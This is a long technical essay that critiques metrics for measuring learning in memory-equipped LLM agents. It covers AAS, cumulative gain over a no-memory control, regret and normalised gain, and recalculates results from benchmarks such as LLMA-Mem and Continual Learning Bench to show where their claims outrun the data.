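AAS is an odd choice for this system because the first five tasks, which the agents attempt before LLMA-Mem has written any procedures, carry 19.5% of the weight.

The choice of settings is another reason for caution. On the coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, Wu, Luo and colleagues tried six versions of LLMA-Mem that differed in how often it wrote procedures and whether agents shared their memories. The no-memory control had an AAS of 48.01. Four of the six versions scored below it, at 45.07, 46.87, 46.92 and 47.30, one scored 48.62, and the best scored 49.43. The main comparison uses the best version, and its 1.42-point lead is probably partly luck because it was the highest of six attempts on the same tasks.

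### The same results as plain averages

Wu, Luo and colleagues don't report the plain average of S_t, but readers can recover it by averaging the mean task score and the mean communication score. The table shows how each number changes from the no-memory control to LLMA-Mem, with the plain average recalculated from those two means.

| Model and domain | Task score | Communication score | Plain average of S_t | AAS |
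|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, coding | +0.57 | +2.46 | +1.52 | +0.60 |
| Claude, research | +2.50 | −4.86 | −1.18 | +0.83 |
| Claude, databases | +0.61 | +0.24 | +0.43 | +1.17 |
| DeepSeek, coding | +1.03 | +2.90 | +1.97 | +1.20 |
| DeepSeek, research | −0.43 | +7.17 | +3.37 | +5.92 |
| DeepSeek, databases | 0.00 | −1.33 | −0.67 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3-next, coding | +1.67 | −0.34 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3-next, research | +10.67 | −1.90 | +4.39 | −0.59 |
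| Qwen3-next, databases | +1.41 | −3.77 | −1.18 | +2.37 |
| Qwen3-32B, coding | +0.44 | +2.46 | +1.45 | +1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B, research | +1.61 | +0.45 | +1.03 | +1.44 |
| Qwen3-32B, databases | −0.59 | +10.11 | +4.76 | +3.19 |

In 4 of the 12 rows, memory improved either AAS or the plain average, but not both. For Claude on research, and for DeepSeek and Qwen3-next on databases, AAS rose while the plain average fell. If the published averages are complete, memory helped these teams early in the stream and hurt them later. Agent B would show roughly the same pattern if its gains kept falling until they were negative.

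Qwen3-next on research is the reverse, and the only case that Wu, Luo and colleagues count as a failure. They attribute the drop in AAS to a lower communication score. But that score fell by only 1.90 points while the task score rose by 10.67, so the combined average rose by more than 4. For AAS to fall, the team with memory must have done worse than the control on early tasks and much better on later ones, again assuming complete averages. An evaluator looking for learning would want to find that pattern, even though it lowers AAS.

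That assumption is shaky. Most of the database task scores look like pass rates. A score of 71.00 fits 71 passes out of 100, but 69.39 looks like 68 out of 98, 69.70 like 69 out of 99, and one of A-Mem's scores, 71.59, like 63 out of 88. So some averages probably leave out tasks, perhaps because the run crashed. If two tasks out of 100 are missing from an average of 70, including them could lower it by up to 1.4 points, which is more than any of the three falls in the plain average. Missing tasks could also explain part of the odd result for Qwen3-next on research, if crashed runs counted as zero in AAS but were left out of the averages. Of the four disagreements, DeepSeek on databases is the least likely to be affected by missing tasks, because both task scores are 71.00.

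The cumulative gains allow a partial check, because the final cumulative gain divided by the number of tasks should equal the change in the plain average. For DeepSeek this gives 1.67 on coding and 3.22 on research, close to the recalculated 1.97 and 3.37 and further from the AAS changes of 1.20 and 5.92. The figures for MARBLE agree less well. Wu, Luo and colleagues write that its cumulative gain with DeepSeek ended substantially below zero, but its published averages on research imply a small positive gain.

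Over all 12 rows, the average improvement is about the same by either measure, 1.4 points for the plain average and 1.5 for AAS, so the finding of a modest average benefit stands. But the recalculation undercuts the idea that the benefit grew with experience. AAS rose by less than the plain average in six rows, one of them by only 0.03, and by more in the other six, so the gains didn't tend to come late overall.

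A more basic problem with the two largest AAS gains is that the task score fell in both. DeepSeek's 321.8 points of cumulative gain on research came entirely from higher communication scores. Better communication may be valuable, but few people would say it means the team got better at research.

Many of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance, and Wu, Luo and colleagues give no error bars. If the runs with and without memory had different pass-or-fail results on a fifth of the database tasks by luck alone, the chance error in the AAS difference would be about 3 points. That is as large as nearly every AAS change in the table.

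The noise is worse in their test of team size, which used teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. The first task accounts for 21% of the weight in AAS, and the first four account for 57%. Wu, Luo and colleagues conclude that smaller teams can outperform larger ones in the long run through stronger learning. Their examples are Qwen3-32B, where three agents had an AAS of 59.21 and five had 58.45, and Claude, where five had 62.57 and seven had 62.21. These differences are too small, on too few tasks, to support that conclusion.

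In all 16 combinations of model and team size, AAS was lower than the plain average, which suggests that scores rose during the stream. Wu, Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulated experience, but they report no control without memory for this test. Every team faced the same 16 tasks, presumably in the same order. The numbers would look much the same if the later tasks were easier, or if early crashes counted as zero.

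## Cumulative gain over a no-memory control

The cumulative gain is the running total of an agent's gains over its no-memory control. After task t, it is

G_t = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_t

If an agent scores 10, 0 and 20 points more than the no-memory control on its first three tasks, its cumulative gain G_t is 10, then 10, then 30. Papers usually plot G_t against t and note that the line rises. A rising line shows that memory is helping, but not that it is helping more than before.

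### What the subtraction removes

Suppose that the agent without memory would average c_t over many attempts at task t, and that memory adds m_t to this. On any one attempt, luck shifts the stateful score by e_t and the control's score by u_t. Then

stateful score = c_t + m_t + e_t

control's score = c_t + u_t

g_t = m_t + e_t − u_t

The task's shared difficulty, c_t, cancels out of the gain, so agent C in the ten-task example has a gain of 13 on every task, although its scores range from 43 to 73.

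Subtracting task by task doesn't change the average gain, but it does change how sure we can be of it. If C and the control had attempted separate sets of ten tasks with the same spread of difficulty, the standard error (the typical chance error) of C's 13-point lead would be 4.8 points. On the same ten tasks it is zero, because C leads by exactly 13 on each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule for two models, A and B, that answer the same n questions. Compared with using separate questions, the variance of the difference between their averages falls by

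2 × Cov(x_A, x_B) / n

where x_A and x_B are the scores that each model would average on a question over many attempts. The covariance is large when the models find the same questions hard. In an example of Miller's with a correlation of 0.5 and no luck, this formula cuts the variance in half (not by a third, as the paper has it). A stateful run and its control use the same model, so their scores should usually be more closely correlated than that.

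Subtracting the control's score doesn't cancel luck, because each gain contains the luck of both runs. If the two are independent and equally large, their combined variance is twice that of one run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that once models answer the same questions, variation between repeated attempts usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models was about 6 percentage points with separate questions and 4 with the same ones. Also averaging over repeated attempts reduced it to 1 or 2. This is harder to do for an agent with memory, because its memory on task 50 depends on tasks 1 to 49, so each repeat has to cover the whole stream.

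Difficulty can also affect the gain through m_t, because memory may help more or less with hard tasks than with easy ones. Zheng and colleagues found both. On their database tasks, adding past successes to the prompt raised the success rate from 70% to 76% on easy tasks and from 49% to 62% on hard ones. On their knowledge-graph tasks, it raised the rate from 48% to 84% when the solution took two steps, but only from 4% to 8% when it took seven. If a stream of those database tasks got steadily harder, the gains could grow even if the memory stopped changing early on. In a similar stream of the knowledge-graph tasks, the gains would shrink. The ceiling on scores also makes gains depend on difficulty, because an agent can't gain 20 points on a task where the control already scores 95.

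### Slope and bend

The difference between G_t and G_(t−1) is g_t, so the slope of the line is the current gain. The line rises where memory helps, is flat where it makes no difference and falls where it hurts. If the benefit is growing, the line gets steeper.

| After task | Agent A (improving) | Agent B (fading) | Agent C (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 39 |
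| 4 | 10 | 100 | 52 |
| 5 | 20 | 110 | 65 |
| 6 | 30 | 120 | 78 |
| 7 | 50 | 130 | 91 |
| 8 | 70 | 130 | 104 |
| 9 | 100 | 130 | 117 |
| 10 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

All three agents end with a cumulative gain of 130, ten times their average gain of 13. A's line is flat at first and then steepens, B's starts steep and levels off, and C's is straight. A quick check is to compare the total at the halfway point with half the final total, 65. A has only 20 by then, so most of its gains came later, while B already has 110.

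A rising curve shows that memory keeps helping. Wu, Luo and colleagues write that it indicates that memory continually improves performance over time, which is easy to misread as saying that the agent keeps getting better. C's line rises from start to finish, although its memory adds no more on task 10 than on task 1. B's line rises until task 7, while its gain per task falls from 30 to 10.

The same thing could easily happen with real agents. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let coding agents manage their own memories over 400 steps of a stream of abstract puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy was 40% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 58% and fell to 48% by step 400. The benefit had shrunk from 18 points to 8, but the cumulative gain line would still be rising, with a slope of 8. GLM 5.2's accuracy peaked at 44%,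 then fell back to its no-memory level of 22%, which would make the line flat.

A flat stretch is therefore worse news than it may seem. It means that memory has stopped helping altogether, not just that it has stopped getting better. And a total well above zero is no guarantee that memory is still worth having. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% without memory to a peak of 40% with it, then down to 18%. By that point its memory was costing it 10 points per task, but the gains from earlier in the stream could keep its total positive for a long time. (Luck can also make the total drift up or down for long stretches, even if memory does nothing.)

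### How the measures are related

The stateful run's scores up to task t add up to G_t more than the control's do. Dividing by t gives the gap between the two running means:

AS(t) of the stateful run − AS(t) of the control = G_t / t

After five tasks, for example, agent B's running mean is 68 and the control's is 46. The gap of 22 is B's cumulative gain of 110 divided by 5. Averaging these gaps over the whole stream gives the difference between the two averages of running means:

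gap in AAS = (G_1/1 + G_2/2 + … + G_T/T) / T

All these measures are weighted sums of the same gains. The final cumulative gain weights each gain by 1, and the final gap between running means weights each by 1/T. The gap in AAS uses the declining weights w_i from the previous section. None of the weights is negative, so an agent with a constant positive gain gets a positive result on every measure. A measure of growth must give early gains negative weights. The simplest is the mean gain in the second half of the stream minus the mean gain in the first half, which is 18 for A, −18 for B and 0 for C.

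The gap between running means is also better to plot than G_t for seeing whether the benefit is growing. It widens only when the new gain is larger than the average of all earlier gains, so a constant advantage appears as a level line instead of a rising one. But like any running mean, it lags behind recent changes.

These links can show when the gains in a published result occurred. On the research tasks with DeepSeek, LLMA-Mem's gap over the control averaged 5.92 points over the stream but ended at 3.22 (the final total of 321.8 divided by 100 tasks). The gap must have been wider earlier, so a disproportionate share of this large total came from the early tasks. Wu, Luo and colleagues present the total as a stable accumulation of gains.

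### A growing lead and a steady one

*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in a system that speeds up agents. While an agent is waiting, a small, cheap model predicts what will happen next, and the system starts on the following step. If the prediction is right, the work is already done. If it is wrong, the system discards that work. The scores measure the accuracy of the small model's predictions, not the agent's success at its tasks. After each task, the system adds to the small model's memory which actions followed which, examples of what happened and, in some versions, the wrong predictions. The control is the same small model without this memory.

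Li and colleagues recorded the agent's actions once and replayed them for every version of the small model, so all versions had to guess the same steps. This makes the comparison cleaner than in most agent tests, where the two runs begin with the same task but face different situations as soon as their actions differ.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory | Lead over the stream |
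|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 134 | 16.3% | 40.0% | Grew early, then levelled off |
| PDDL (planning) | 60 | 17.6% | 33.8% | Grew in the second half |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 300 | 20.5% | 27.5% | Grew |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 164 | 12.7% | 19.9% | Steady |
| WebArena (websites) | 812 | 19.8% | 23.7% | Steady |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 910 | 12.5% | 17.4% | Steady |

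The plots show running accuracy, so the gap between the lines is roughly G_t/t, though Li and colleagues pool all steps, which gives tasks with more steps more weight. On ALFWorld, accuracy with memory climbs quickly to about 40% and stays there, while the control stays near 16%. The cumulative gain would curve upward early and then rise at a nearly constant rate of about 24 points per task. A sliding-window plot of estimated time savings supports this. With memory, the savings start near the control's 28% and grow to more than 50%.

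On the planning tasks, running accuracy rose from about 24% to 34% over the second half of the stream. If the two halves had about the same number of steps, accuracy in the second half alone must have averaged about 44%, so the lead grew faster than it appears to in the plot.

On the two web benchmarks, memory kept a steady lead of 3 to 5 points with no strong upward trend. Li and colleagues conclude that these gains come mainly from what the memory contains, not from continued accumulation. This seems right, but it doesn't fit their abstract, which states that the gains "grow continuously as memory accumulates". The cumulative gain on these benchmarks would look like agent C's straight line, and anyone who took a rising line for continued learning would be misled. (The plots show the best of six memory versions for each benchmark, which flatters memory a little. On WebArena, though, all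 six beat the control.)

These results also show why final totals from different streams aren't comparable. A lead of 3.9 points per task across WebArena's 812 tasks adds up to about 3,170 points, and so does a lead of 23.7 points per task across ALFWorld's 134. The two cumulative gain lines would end at almost the same height, even though the benefit per task was six times as large on ALFWorld.

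### The works cited for the measure

Wu, Luo and colleagues credit the cumulative gain to two earlier works, neither of which defines it. They call it CMA, which one of their captions expands to "cumulative moving average", although the formula is a sum. One of the earlier works, LifelongAgentBench by Zheng and colleagues, describes the agent's goal as maximizing its total expected reward, but reports the success rate with different numbers of past successes in the prompt. Readers can subtract the rate with no past successes from the other rates to get a mean gain, but they can't tell when in the stream the gains occurred.

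The other is a two-page summary of a doctoral project by Serrano, *Inter-Task Similarity for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Tasks*. It concerns programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Serrano requires that a lifelong learner need no more data for each task than a learner that starts from scratch, use no more storage than a collection of separate learners, and not get worse at old tasks. The data requirement compares the lifelong learner with a control on each task, but it measures how much practice each learner needs instead of how well it scores.

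Serrano also reports a "transfer ratio", which Arredondo Serrano, Martínez Carranza and Sucar Succar (2021) define in a longer technical report with the same title. It is the total reward of a learner that starts with knowledge from another task, divided by the total reward of one that starts without it. The ratio was 1.28 when a learner moved from a small grid game to a larger version of it. When the learner moved to the larger version from an unrelated taxi game, the ratio was 0.06, so the old knowledge greatly reduced its total reward.

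Of the measures in the two works, this ratio is the closest to the cumulative gain. It uses the same kind of totals, but divides them instead of subtracting, and it covers the training for one task instead of a stream of tasks. In the ten-task example it would be 590/460, or 1.28, for all three agents, so it can't show growth either.

### Regret in online learning

Cumulative gain is related to regret, an older measure from online learning, which studies programs that make a series of decisions and find out the loss from each one afterwards. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) defines regret as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. For example, someone who follows a different weather forecaster each day would compare their losses with those from always following the forecaster who turned out to be best. A learner performs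 well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss then approaches that of the best fixed decision or falls below it.

Regret and cumulative gain both compare a learner's total with another total on the same sequence. Regret uses a demanding comparator that can be picked only in hindsight, while cumulative gain uses the same agent with no experience. When an agent learns well, its regret curve therefore flattens and its cumulative gain curve gets steeper.

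We can connect the two by imagining a fixed set of notes that would have raised the control's score by b points on every task, if the agent had received them before task 1. Measured against those notes, the agent's regret after t tasks is R_t = bt − G_t, so

G_t = bt − R_t

If the agent gradually learns everything in the notes, its regret stops growing and the slope of G_t approaches b. A successful learner's line should therefore bend upward at first and then straighten, as the line for ALFWorld would. A straight stretch late in the stream doesn't rule out earlier learning.

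Final regret doesn't distinguish the three agents any better than final gain does. If the ideal notes were worth 30 points per task, each agent would finish with a regret of 300 − 130 = 170. But A would add nothing to its regret on the last two tasks, while B would add 30 on each of the last three.

For language-model agents, regret is much harder to measure than gain over a no-memory control. Finding the best notes would mean trying every possible set on the whole stream, while the control needs only one extra run. The theory of regret also doesn't fully apply to these agents. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that in the classical model, an action affects only the payoff of the current round. What an agent explores or writes down also affects its scores on later tasks, and an agent with memory relies on that effect.

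A fixed comparator also makes less sense when the environment changes. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) describes "dynamic regret", which compares the learner with the best decision at each step. This standard is harder to meet, but it may be fairer for a stream like the database test in which the designers rename tables halfway through. Notes with either the old or the new table names would be wrong for half of that test.

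## Scaling the gain by the room for improvement

A gain has the same units as the scores it is calculated from, so averaging gains from tasks scored in different units can give absurd results. Asawa and colleagues tested agents on six task streams in Continual Learning Bench, the benchmark that includes the product-review database. One agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used a notepad as its memory. The notepad raised the agent's total score on five streams, by between 0.8 and 16.2 points. On the sixth, poker, scores are in big blinds (the larger of two compulsory bets), and the notepad lowered the total by 201.6. The six raw gains average −29. If poker were scored in chips, at ten to the big blind, the same play would bring the average to −331.

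Normalised gain removes the units by dividing the mean gain by the most that memory could have added:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − control mean) / (maximum − control mean)

A value of 1 means memory raised the agent's score to the maximum, and 0 means it made no difference. The notepad agent's six normalised gains average +18%.

For a single case, take Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a stream of 12 sales forecasts with a maximum score of 1 each. Its scores add up to 9.573 and its cumulative gain is 4.537, so the control's scores add up to 5.036. Totals give the same answer as means:

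4.537 / (12 − 5.036) = 0.65

Memory covered 65% of the distance between the control and a perfect set of forecasts.

The division also matters when comparing models on the same task. Anthropic reports that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play of the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. If memory added 10 points out of 100 for the older model and 30 for the newer one, and both scored 20 without memory, their normalised gains would also differ by a factor of three. If the newer model instead scored 60 without memory, they would differ by a factor of six.

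Normalised gain uses only averages, so it can't show whether a benefit grew. In the ten-task example it is 13/54, or 24%, for all three agents.

### Physics courses and the starting score

The formula comes from research on physics teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. A class that starts with an average of 80% can gain at most 20 points, while one that starts at 30% can gain 70. Hake divided each class's average gain by the most it could have gained. According to the University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness*, this ratio, the normalised gain, averaged 0.23 in courses without interactive teaching and 0.48 in courses with it.

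Unlike a no-memory control, Hake's baseline comes from the start of the course. A class's gain therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed during the term, which is why Hake needed the traditional courses for comparison.

Whether the division is fair depends on how learning works. Suppose each week of study closes a fixed fraction k of the remaining distance to the maximum. After t weeks the normalised gain is 1 − (1 − k)^t, which doesn't depend on the starting score, so it measures how fast someone learns. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defend it as a way to estimate learning rates. But if study instead adds a fixed number of points, normalised gain gives higher values to students who start high. On a 100-point test, 10 extra points count as 0.11 from a start of 10 and 0.5 from a start of 80.

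Agents can close a similar fraction of the distance to a perfect score on easy and hard tasks, or very different fractions. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, past successes helped agents close 20% of that distance on easy database tasks and 25% on hard ones. On knowledge-graph tasks, past successes helped them close 69% of it when the solution took two steps and 4% when it took seven.

Hake found no correlation between a class's normalised gain and its starting score, and argued that this made very different classes comparable. Later studies disagree about this. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found a correlation of 0.43 in results from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores, had no reliable correlation with the starting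 score. In 43 courses, they also compared men with women, who usually started lower. Men gained more in 33 of them by normalised gain but in only 22 by Cohen's d.

Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased towards groups that start high. The correlation between starting score and normalised gain doesn't prove this alone, because better-prepared students may really learn faster. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, mention that Coletta and Phillips also found a positive correlation, but a later meta-analysis found none. Coletta still defends the measure, for example in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Coletta and Steinert, 2020).

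Researchers also dispute whether averages of normalised gains mean anything. Burkholder, Walsh and Holmes (2020), in *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories*, argued that they don't, because the gains of different classes roughly follow a Cauchy distribution, whose outliers are so extreme that it has no mean. Coletta (2023), in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*, replied that the gains follow a normal distribution. Cauchy-like outliers can arise when we divide by a number that may come close to zero. For an agent, the divisor is close to zero when the control's mean is near the maximum, and a little luck then produces an enormous normalised gain or loss.

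Users of the measure must also choose whether to divide before or after averaging. *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006) shows that normalising a class's average scores generally gives a different result from averaging its students' normalised gains. In the ten-task example, dividing task by task and then averaging gives 23.5% for agent A, 25.5% for B and 24.9% for C, whereas averaging first gives 24.1% for all three. On pass-or-fail tasks, dividing first gives an undefined result if the control passes any task, because the denominator for that task is zero. Asawa and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the stream before they divide.

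### Six streams with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, has 301 tasks in six streams.

| Stream | Tasks | What the agent does | What it can learn | Maximum per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Fixes bugs in two Python projects in few steps | Where the code is and how to test it | 1 |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Maps the radio channels in use, including silent ones | The full set of transmitters | 1 |
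| Cohort Studies | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease | Risk factors shared by five differently biased studies | 0.162 bits |
| Database Exploration | 40 | Answers questions with few exploratory queries | The database's structure and quirks | 1 |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Plays opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses | 9.49 big blinds |
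| Sales Prediction | 12 | Forecasts sales for three furniture stores | Growth rates and price effects | 1 |

Each stream had to meet the benchmark's rules on room for improvement, shared structure and feedback. Requiring room for improvement also keeps the denominator of the normalised gain well away from zero. Two authors checked each stream. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early tasks was reusable, and whether scores would measurably improve. The experts spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

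Cohort Studies may not fit the feedback rule, because the agent never sees its scores there and can learn only by noticing how the studies agree or conflict. Asawa and colleagues also found the least learning on this stream.

The database stream has the most elaborate change of environment. After question 20, the designers add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old prices in place. They add a column for verified reviews but fill in only 70% of it. They split some review dates into year and month, and delete 30% of the original dates. They also replace one table, leaving an incomplete copy behind under a new name. Some of the agent's old queries will still run but return wrong answers, and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as using up all 15 queries. The agent knows that a migration has happened, as Asawa explained in a talk in August 2026, but it has to work out which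 of its notes are still true.

### What the benchmark found

The simplest memory system in the test, which Asawa and colleagues call in-context learning (ICL), keeps the whole history in the prompt. With the notepad system, the agent updates its own notes at every turn. Mem0 retrieves its ten most relevant memories at each step, and ACE updates a "playbook" after each task. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

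Asawa and colleagues combined these systems with five models from late 2025 and early 2026. They ran each combination five times on each stream, except that for Codex they could usually afford only one run. They shuffled the tasks within each phase where the design allowed.

They report two averages over the six streams. One is the normalised gain. The other, normalised reward, replaces the agent's own control with a fixed reference, the no-memory score of GPT-5.4 with the plain prompt:

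normalised reward = (stateful mean − reference) / (maximum − reference)

| Memory system and model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
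| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
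| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history leads on both measures, though its lead over Claude Code in gain is well within the margins of error. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems on most tasks. The ACE results support this, since ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history on the same model and gained less than half as much. But the conclusion is too strong for Mem0, whose average gain with GPT-5.4 was the same as the full history's. Mem0's normalised gain was higher on three streams and lower on the other three.

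Asawa's tentative explanation in the talk was that more processing can fill the prompt with unrelated material, and that an agent may be too confident in notes it has already written. The length of the streams probably matters too, because much of the history from 12 to 120 tasks can still fit in the prompt. Asawa said that full history might do worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

The leading agent's average hides large differences between streams. The means and normalised gains below are recalculated from its published totals.

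| Stream | Control mean | Stateful mean | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 0.371 | 0.513 | 22.6% |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 0.220 | 0.406 | 24.0% |
| Cohort Studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 6.9% |
| Database Exploration | 0.163 | 0.375 | 25.3% |
| Exploitable Poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 2.8% |
| Sales Prediction | 0.432 | 0.835 | 70.9% |

Each stream counts equally, whatever its length, so the 12 sales forecasts contribute nearly half of the 25.4% average. Without them, the average would be 16.3%. This agent matches Claude Code's 65.1% on sales, although Asawa and colleagues write that no full-history agent does. On poker, the same agent has a normalised reward of 20.5%, almost all of it because Sonnet 4.6 without memory already played far better than GPT-5.4.

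In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only these twelve systems, without newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Its averages differ somewhat from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history still has the highest reward, at 19.6%, but ties with Claude Code on gain, at 24.1%. Opus 4.7's reward is 18.3% on the leaderboard and 10.2% in the paper. The totals for the spectrum stream are the same in both, so the differences must come from the other streams or from how the leaderboard combines them.

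### Gains at changes of environment and between them

Asawa and colleagues also split the normalised gain into two parts. They divide each stream into phases, such as the questions before and after the database migration. One part, "stability", comes from the first task of each phase, when the agent has only its experience from earlier phases to draw on. The other, "plasticity", comes from all remaining tasks, when it has had some feedback on the current phase. In terms of gains:

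stability = (sum of gains on first tasks) / (T × (maximum − control mean))

plasticity = (sum of all other gains) / (T × (maximum − control mean))

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. The notepad system with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, while Claude Code and the full-history agents generally had the most plasticity. ACE and the full-history GPT-5.4 agent had almost no stability, which Asawa and colleagues interpret as a loss of information when the environment changed.

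The formula does not fully measure what these labels describe. The first task of the whole stream counts towards stability, although the agent has no experience to retain yet. If the environment in the ten-task example changes after task 5, the "first tasks" are tasks 1 and 6.

| | Agent A (improving) | Agent B (fading) | Agent C (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 1.9% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Plasticity | 22.2% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
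| Normalised gain | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

B, the agent whose advantage disappears, has the most stability, mainly because of its 30-point gain on task 1.

The size of the stability part also depends on how many phases the designers created. The spectrum stream has three phases in 90 scans, so perfect scores on the first scan of each phase could contribute only about 4 percentage points. Yet Asawa and colleagues report stability figures of 13.5% and 9% for two agents on this stream. They may have calculated these from the first scans alone, without scaling them down to a share of the whole stream.

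One of their examples shows that a task's position in a phase doesn't reliably identify the kind of failure. On the fifteenth of the 20 cohort studies, an agent gave 28 of the 36 patient groups identical survival estimates. It had decided that the group definitions belonged to another kind of study, although it had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies. The formula counts this task under plasticity because it was the third in its phase, but the agent's mistake was to ignore what it had already seen.

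A simpler check on retention would leave out task 1 and compare the average gain just after each change with the average gain just before it. Each stream has so few changes that the check would need many runs to be reliable.

### Weak controls and the fixed reference

The normalised gain can also be written as

1 − (maximum − stateful mean) / (maximum − control mean)

For any given stateful score below the maximum, a lower control score gives a higher normalised gain. If scores have no lower limit, a low enough control score can bring the gain arbitrarily close to 100%.

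On Cohort Studies, the notepad system with Sonnet 4.6 has the highest gain of all twelve systems, 0.795, and the lowest total score, −0.784. A score below zero means that the estimates were worse than giving every patient group the study's overall survival rate. The system's no-memory control scored even lower, at −1.579. Normalising the gain doesn't correct the ranking, because 0.795 / (3.24 + 1.579) is 16.5%, also the highest figure on that stream. Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt scored 0.577 without memory, so the control's low score must be due to the notepad software or bad luck rather than the model.

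Asawa accepted in the talk that a weak system can look great on gain, and argued that nobody should reduce learning to a single number. The benchmark therefore reports normalised reward and cost beside the gain. Normalised reward compares every system with the same reference, so a poor control can't raise it. The notepad system's reward on Cohort Studies is −79%, which makes the problem obvious. But reward also reflects ability the model had from the start, as the poker result shows, so it can't replace the gain.

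Another problem is how much that −79% affects the average. The notepad system's normalised reward averages 20% on the other five streams, but including this one, which has a very small maximum score, lowers the average to 3.5%.

### Unlimited losses and unreachable maximums

Normalised gain can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. If memory lowers an agent's mean score from 0.9 to 0.8, its normalised gain is −0.1/0.1, or −1.0. The same 0.1 drop from 0.1 to 0.0 gives −0.1/0.9, or −0.11. In an average over several streams, a small drop on an easy stream can therefore cancel a rise to a perfect score on another.

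The same problem occurs in physics education research, where an individual student's normalised gain can be as low as about −32, according to Nissen and colleagues. Marx and Cummings proposed "normalised change", which divides losses by the starting score instead and so keeps every value between −1 and 1. For the two agents above, this swaps the figures, giving −0.11 for the fall from 0.9 and −1.0 for the fall from 0.1. Normalised change also makes no sense when scores can be negative, as in poker. It is better to choose streams on which the control scores well below the maximum. In Continual Learning Bench, the worst normalised gain on any stream is −48%, for the notepad system with GPT-5.4 on Cohort Studies.

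A "fraction of the available improvement" also means something different on each stream, because the maximum score is set differently and may be unrealistic. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards. On the database stream, it requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, which would take a lot of luck on the first question. On the bug-fixing stream, it requires solving every issue in one step. If the realistic minimum were five steps, the highest achievable score would be 0.9, and the leading agent's normalised gain on that stream would be 26.9% instead of 22.6%.

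### The control's missing noise

Asawa and colleagues ran the control only once for each system and stream. They argue that it needs no repeats because an agent without memory isn't affected by the order of the tasks. They are right about order, but the agent's score can still vary by chance. The published error bars omit this variation, and in the tables for individual streams they are identical for total score and gain. For example, Claude Code's poker total is 343.0 ± 29.4 and its gain is 58.5 ± 29.4.

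If one control run varies as much as one stateful run, the correct error bar for the gain is √6 (about 2.4) times as wide as the published one. The leading result would then be 25.4% ± 8.8 instead of ± 3.6. This wider error bar is probably too pessimistic, because the effects of luck can build up through memory in a stateful run but not in a control run. On the spectrum stream, all twelve controls have the same total to two decimal places, so luck can hardly affect the controls there.

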